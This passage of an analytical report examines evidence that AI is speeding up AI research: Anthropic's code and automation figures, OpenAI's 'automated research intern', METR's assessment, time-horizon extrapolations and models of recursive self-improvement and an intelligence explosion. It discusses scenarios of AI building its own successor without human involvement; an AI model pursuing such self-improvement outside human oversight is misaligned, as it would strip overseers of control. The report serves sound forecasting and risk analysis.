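| Anthropic | Better next step than a researcher who took a detour | 64% (April) | A Claude model |
| Anthropic | Staff output with AI compared with none | 4-fold (March), 12-fold (October) | The staff themselves |
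| OpenAI | Successful 4-to-8-hour tasks that needed human intervention | Over half | An AI classifier |

### The code that Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. This figure may be slightly too low, because the software that counts Claude's lines misses some of them and the remaining lines include code generated by other programs. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

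The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Because much of the code is extra, an 80% share doesn't mean that Claude has taken over four fifths of the work engineers used to do.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that sharply reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but without Claude the company would probably have left the errors alone, so the fixes did not save four years of work.

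### The scale behind "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most for the result.

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
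| AL5 | The whole job, with no person involved |

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated under close direction on roughly another two thirds, which put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above.

Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. To reach that level, an AI system would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. An agent that does everything after the first prompt is still at AL4 if a person chose the task and supervises the work. Anthropic also says Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals.

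Claude models assigned the ratings based on Slack messages and other work records. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. It also notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements.

Distinguishing AL3 from AL4 takes judgement, and small errors could change the result a lot. If 15% of the work were really at AL4 and 75% at AL3, a rater that mistook 15% of the AL3 work for AL4 would report 26% at AL4. The same rater would probably have reported more than 1% in February too, unless little work had reached AL3 by then. So if Anthropic rated both months the same way, the rise is more believable than the exact level.

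The rise may still exaggerate how much Claude improved. A task counts only once it reaches the threshold, so a modest improvement can add many tasks at once if they were all just below it. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

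Timing code is more objective than having a language model judge it, but the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speed-up as a gain in real training speed. The test is better for comparing models, since each starts from the same code. It also gives Claude a fixed measure to improve, and agents were already better at such tasks than at open-ended research.

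Anthropic's experiment on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one has a similar limitation. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result expected from the strong model. Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

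Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better than what the researcher had done 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

The researcher was easy to beat at these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. With success rates of 64% and 20%, Claude would do as well as the researcher overall only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were unhelpful. If the judge is fair, the improvement between models is evidence of better judgement, but 64% is not Claude's chance of making a better decision than a researcher.

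### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the goal in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI therefore set the target, defined it and judged whether it had been met.

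The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive. OpenAI's data show that agents still receive a lot of direction. For tasks that researchers had given to agents, an AI classifier estimated how long each would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on half of all tasks in that range, they would have completed fewer than a quarter of them without help.

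This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction, but it would contradict a claim that the system can do a day's research alone. The success rates may also be too high, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and outcomes are often unclear in open-ended research.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Six hours an agent spends on a dead end add as much to the total as six hours spent solving a problem.

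OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records on computing, staffing and model performance, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

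The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration.

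METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than a doubling.

Anthropic's estimates had been lower than METR's. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, without claiming a doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's confidence interval covers all three estimates, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks isn't evidence that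 research sped up further over that period.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions about the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

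Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations biased them towards finding one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagrees about Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which METR considers it plausible the models had already crossed. The evidence is uncertain enough that the conclusion can depend on who makes the decision.

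### Why the figures differ so much

Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's progress had only doubled. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. The median answer in a more careful poll of 130 research staff in March was fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. The developers in METR's first trial also believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

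But the staff and METR could both be right if AI sped up coding more than the rest of the work, which is also why AI raised commits far more than releases in Demirer and colleagues' study. Suppose half the time on a research project goes on writing code, and the other half on choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 54% as long (0.5 + 0.5/12), and research goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes the coding 52 times as fast, research goes only 1.96 times as fast, and even faster coding could not more than double the pace on its own.

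This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already seen an example of it. Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems harder to reconcile with faster progress. He finds that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 15 minutes, and that this length has not changed. Yet OpenAI says that success rates have generally risen. Both could be true if most of the improvement was on longer tasks. For example, success could have stayed at 80% on 15-minute tasks while rising from 30% to 50% on four-hour ones.

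Researchers also give agents more ambitious work as the agents improve. A 15-minute task in July may be harder for an agent than a 15-minute task in January, so agents can improve while their success rate stays flat. A flat rate can also mean that users' expectations have risen as fast as the agents' abilities, so people have as many failures to deal with as before.

An agent that fails on one short task in five is too unreliable to leave alone, but it can still save time for a researcher who checks its work. Anthropic's staff mostly use Claude this way. METR was told that research at Anthropic advances mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions. Epoch AI found a similar limit when it tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

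## Forecasts of automated research

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have an AI system that can do a researcher's whole job. Forecasts that one will soon exist mostly extrapolate the growth in time horizons, but they also need assumptions about what a long horizon would mean.

### The extrapolation argument

The case for automated AI research within a few years has five premises.

| Premise | Evidence or assumption |
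|---|---|
| 1. The length of task that agents can finish keeps doubling | Measured up to early 2026, assumed after that |
| 2. Benchmark tasks stand for research tasks | Mostly assumed, and the few direct tests count against it |
| 3. The success rate behind the horizon is good enough | Assumed |
| 4. Checking keeps pace with what agents produce | Assumed, with signs of strain already |
| 5. Faster research produces better agents, which speed up research again | Evidence of some speed-up, but not that it can sustain itself |

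A forecast of automation doesn't depend on the last premise, because that premise concerns what happens once agents do most of the work. A premise can also be partly true. If checking is slow, for example, automation may still come, but later than the trend suggests.

### From 12 hours to a month

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 13.9 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon would take 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9). At 80% success, the model's horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, so reaching a month would take 7.2 doublings. The table shows when agents would reach a one-month horizon at each of METR's January 2026 doubling times.

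| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

Requiring 80% success delays the date by 10 to 22 months, assuming both horizons grow at the same rate. Requiring 99% success delays it much more. METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which would mean agents reach month-long tasks between September 2029 and January 2034, though METR can't measure horizons at that success rate.

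The doubling times predate METR's March 2026 correction, but adjusting for it would barely change the forecast dates. If the correction lowered the newest models' horizons by 20% and left the oldest unchanged, the 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days, and the earliest date would move by two weeks. Uncertainty about the starting point has a much larger effect. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours, which at 131 days per doubling gives dates from July 2026 to November 2027.

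Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, plots a scenario in which horizons double every 3.5 months at first but return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. If the change came all at once on 31 December, agents would reach month-long tasks around the end of May 2027 instead of mid-March. The delay is short because three of the 3.8 doublings would already have happened.

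Even December 2029 is only three years away, so choosing a slower doubling time from the table can't justify a forecast that people will keep doing most AI research for decades. That forecast would require the growth to stop or one of the other premises to be false.

### Long tasks and long projects

Unlike benchmark tasks, research projects often come without a goal or a grader. Many forecasts rely on researchers handing whole projects to agents and judging the results. Kirgis and colleagues, who include the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, designed their shadow evaluations to test this mechanism. They conclude that the best current models can't solve open-ended research questions that take weeks.

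The best reply to them comes from METR's report on Anthropic, where research sped up while agents were still mainly assistants. AI can therefore speed up research before any agent can run a project, and the faster research may produce agents that can. This supports a forecast of faster progress better than a date for full automation, because nobody knows how many doublings of the time horizon good judgement would take, or whether judgement improves as the horizon grows.

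A 50% success rate may be enough for research if someone can recognise a good result, but judging research takes time. If a senior researcher needs a week to judge each month-long project, she can judge about four a month, however many agents the company runs. Anthropic already finds human review a bottleneck for code, even though tests catch some of the errors.

### What the forecasters are predicting

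Forecasts that seem decades apart often concern different milestones. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) warned that AI could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all writing in a personal capacity.

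According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the paper cites projections that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. By the method above, agents would complete tasks of 500 hours (three months of work) with 50% success between May 2027 and December 2028, and with 80% success between March 2028 and October 2030. Mid-2028 is therefore a reasonable estimate from the trend, provided the other premises hold.

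Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) explains the paper's most dramatic figure, which is that in some models progress could become ten times as fast within a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The main reason to expect such a jump is that AI systems can be copied. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI models, and Chan and colleagues think full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

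OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not an estimate of how likely the company is to succeed. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that after METR's November report, he wrote that the intelligence explosion would "be happening in 2027 after all". Mowshowitz,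 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also takes 2027 seriously but gives less than even odds that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gives a much later date for a much harder milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80% likely. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and an even chance only some years later.

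The 2028 and 2050 forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because an AI company could plausibly stop needing engineers long before AI outperformed the best lawyers and teachers. But most people who expect automated research by 2028 also expect it to bring AGI soon afterwards. They therefore disagree with the panel about how much faster progress would become once AI did the research.

### Doubts about language models

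According to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Some people doubt that current methods can go much further. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system can't learn how the physical world works from text alone. The usual reply is that AI research happens almost entirely in code, so an agent might automate much of it without that understanding. Even if human-level intelligence requires a different kind of system, agents that run experiments quickly could help people find it.

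Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, dismissed Kokotajlo's best-known scenario as a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He also rejects using human working time to measure how difficult a task is for AI. If he is right, a model might reach a horizon of 167 hours on tasks that take people a long time but are easy for AI, and the result would reveal little about its ability to do research. But models with longer horizons have also become more useful to researchers, so the horizon probably reflects some ability that matters for research, even if it can't be used to predict when research will be fully automated.

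Malcolm Murray, a risk expert whom Antena 3 also quotes, points to the enormous inertia of the real world. That is a good reason to expect slow change across the economy, but a weaker reason to expect slow automation of AI research, which takes place inside a few companies eager to automate it.

### The feedback loop

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if the company added no people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

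return to research × research gain × capability gain > 1

| Quantity | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth rate of research effort | 1 |
| Research gain | Extra research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 9% |
| Capability gain | Points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient | 6.5 |

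Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Both algorithmic efficiency and research effort (people, chips for experiments and AI labour) have roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if the research gain is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For example, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. It also uses up the easier ideas, so in this calibration, research effort has to double to keep progress at the same pace. If each point raises effort by 15%, 4.5 points raise it about 1.9-fold, which is almost enough. If each point raises effort by 9%, they raise it only about 1.5-fold. In that case, if progress is proportional to effort, the next doubling takes about a third longer than the last, and progress gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips.

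The 9% estimate comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers no clear benefit when it came out in early 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

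That conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The staff probably overestimated their own gain, and people are only one part of research effort. If people account for a third of it, making them four times as productive raises total effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But the current rate may be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the current rate is 19% per point, well above the threshold.

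The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithms improve tenfold a year. That rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort were instead growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so total effort may well be growing faster than the model assumes.

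In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Under the model, this could happen on either side of the threshold, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing and a boost from AI can level off. To show that the loop sustains itself, METR would need evidence that each gain in capability now brings a large enough gain in research.

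### What could slow the loop

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week. Having ten thousand agents propose experiments would not raise that number, so the agents could speed up research only by choosing better experiments or reducing the computing power each one needs. A shortage of chips therefore makes judgement more valuable, and agents did worst at judgement in the shadow evaluations.

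Researchers don't yet know how far clever ideas can replace chips. One study tried to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and computing, but its results were inconclusive. Many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large models, so future ones may be of little use without the chips to train larger models.

Agents may also exhaust the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of code runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, optimisation can at most double its speed. Progress from easy improvements would come in a spurt and then stall until agents could help with the harder ones.

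A large training run also takes three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, as reported by Exame. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how training time limits how fast capability can grow. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into six months (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …). But if every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, and capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

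Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as reaching infinite capability in a finite time. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen in months. A fixed training time rules out the first kind of explosion but not the second, which is the one that worries Chan and colleagues, because four very large improvements in a year could meet their definition. Companies can also improve a model between large training runs.

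Cunningham and colleagues think the loop could accelerate AI's progress on tasks a program can check, such as speeding up code, while AI improves slowly at other work. Scores on well-defined tests would then rise much faster than AI's usefulness in most jobs.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that several of these obstacles could prevent an intelligence explosion, including limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026). But they see preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome the last two.

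METR found no sign at Anthropic of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz says Anthropic removed the analysis of these obstacles, among other material, from the published report.

Political opposition could slow the loop even if technical limits don't. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

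### How earlier forecasts have fared

Experts' forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2 times, although the low end of its range, 1.3, matches the top of Greenblatt's.

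*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and his co-authors in April 2025, has agents fully automating programming and AI research in 2027 and then building a superintelligence, defined as AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*). The team presented 2027 as the most likely year, though some members expected it to take longer. According to Antena 3, by January 2026 Kokotajlo had acknowledged that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and the team had moved its forecasts to the early 2030s for autonomous programming and 2034 for superintelligence.

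He then moved his forecasts earlier. In the spring, he changed his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had published Time Horizon 1.1 and results for new models. In November, he returned to 2027 for the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz calculates that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, which had looked too fast in January.

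Others have changed their minds just as quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and had reversed his view two months later.

Such swings are understandable when a few new results can change the doubling time, but they are a reason not to rely on any one update. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd judged it too early to tell whether progress had sped up, because Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so the case for a real speed-up is now stronger, but it still depends heavily on redacted evidence from one company. According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra of METR,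 who is among those most worried by the report, said the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

None of the dates forecast for fully automated AI research has arrived yet. Kokotajlo's, the end of 2027, will be among the first, and OpenAI's target date is three months later. OpenAI itself judged whether it had built a research intern. An outside assessment of its automated researcher would be much better evidence than another judgment of its own.
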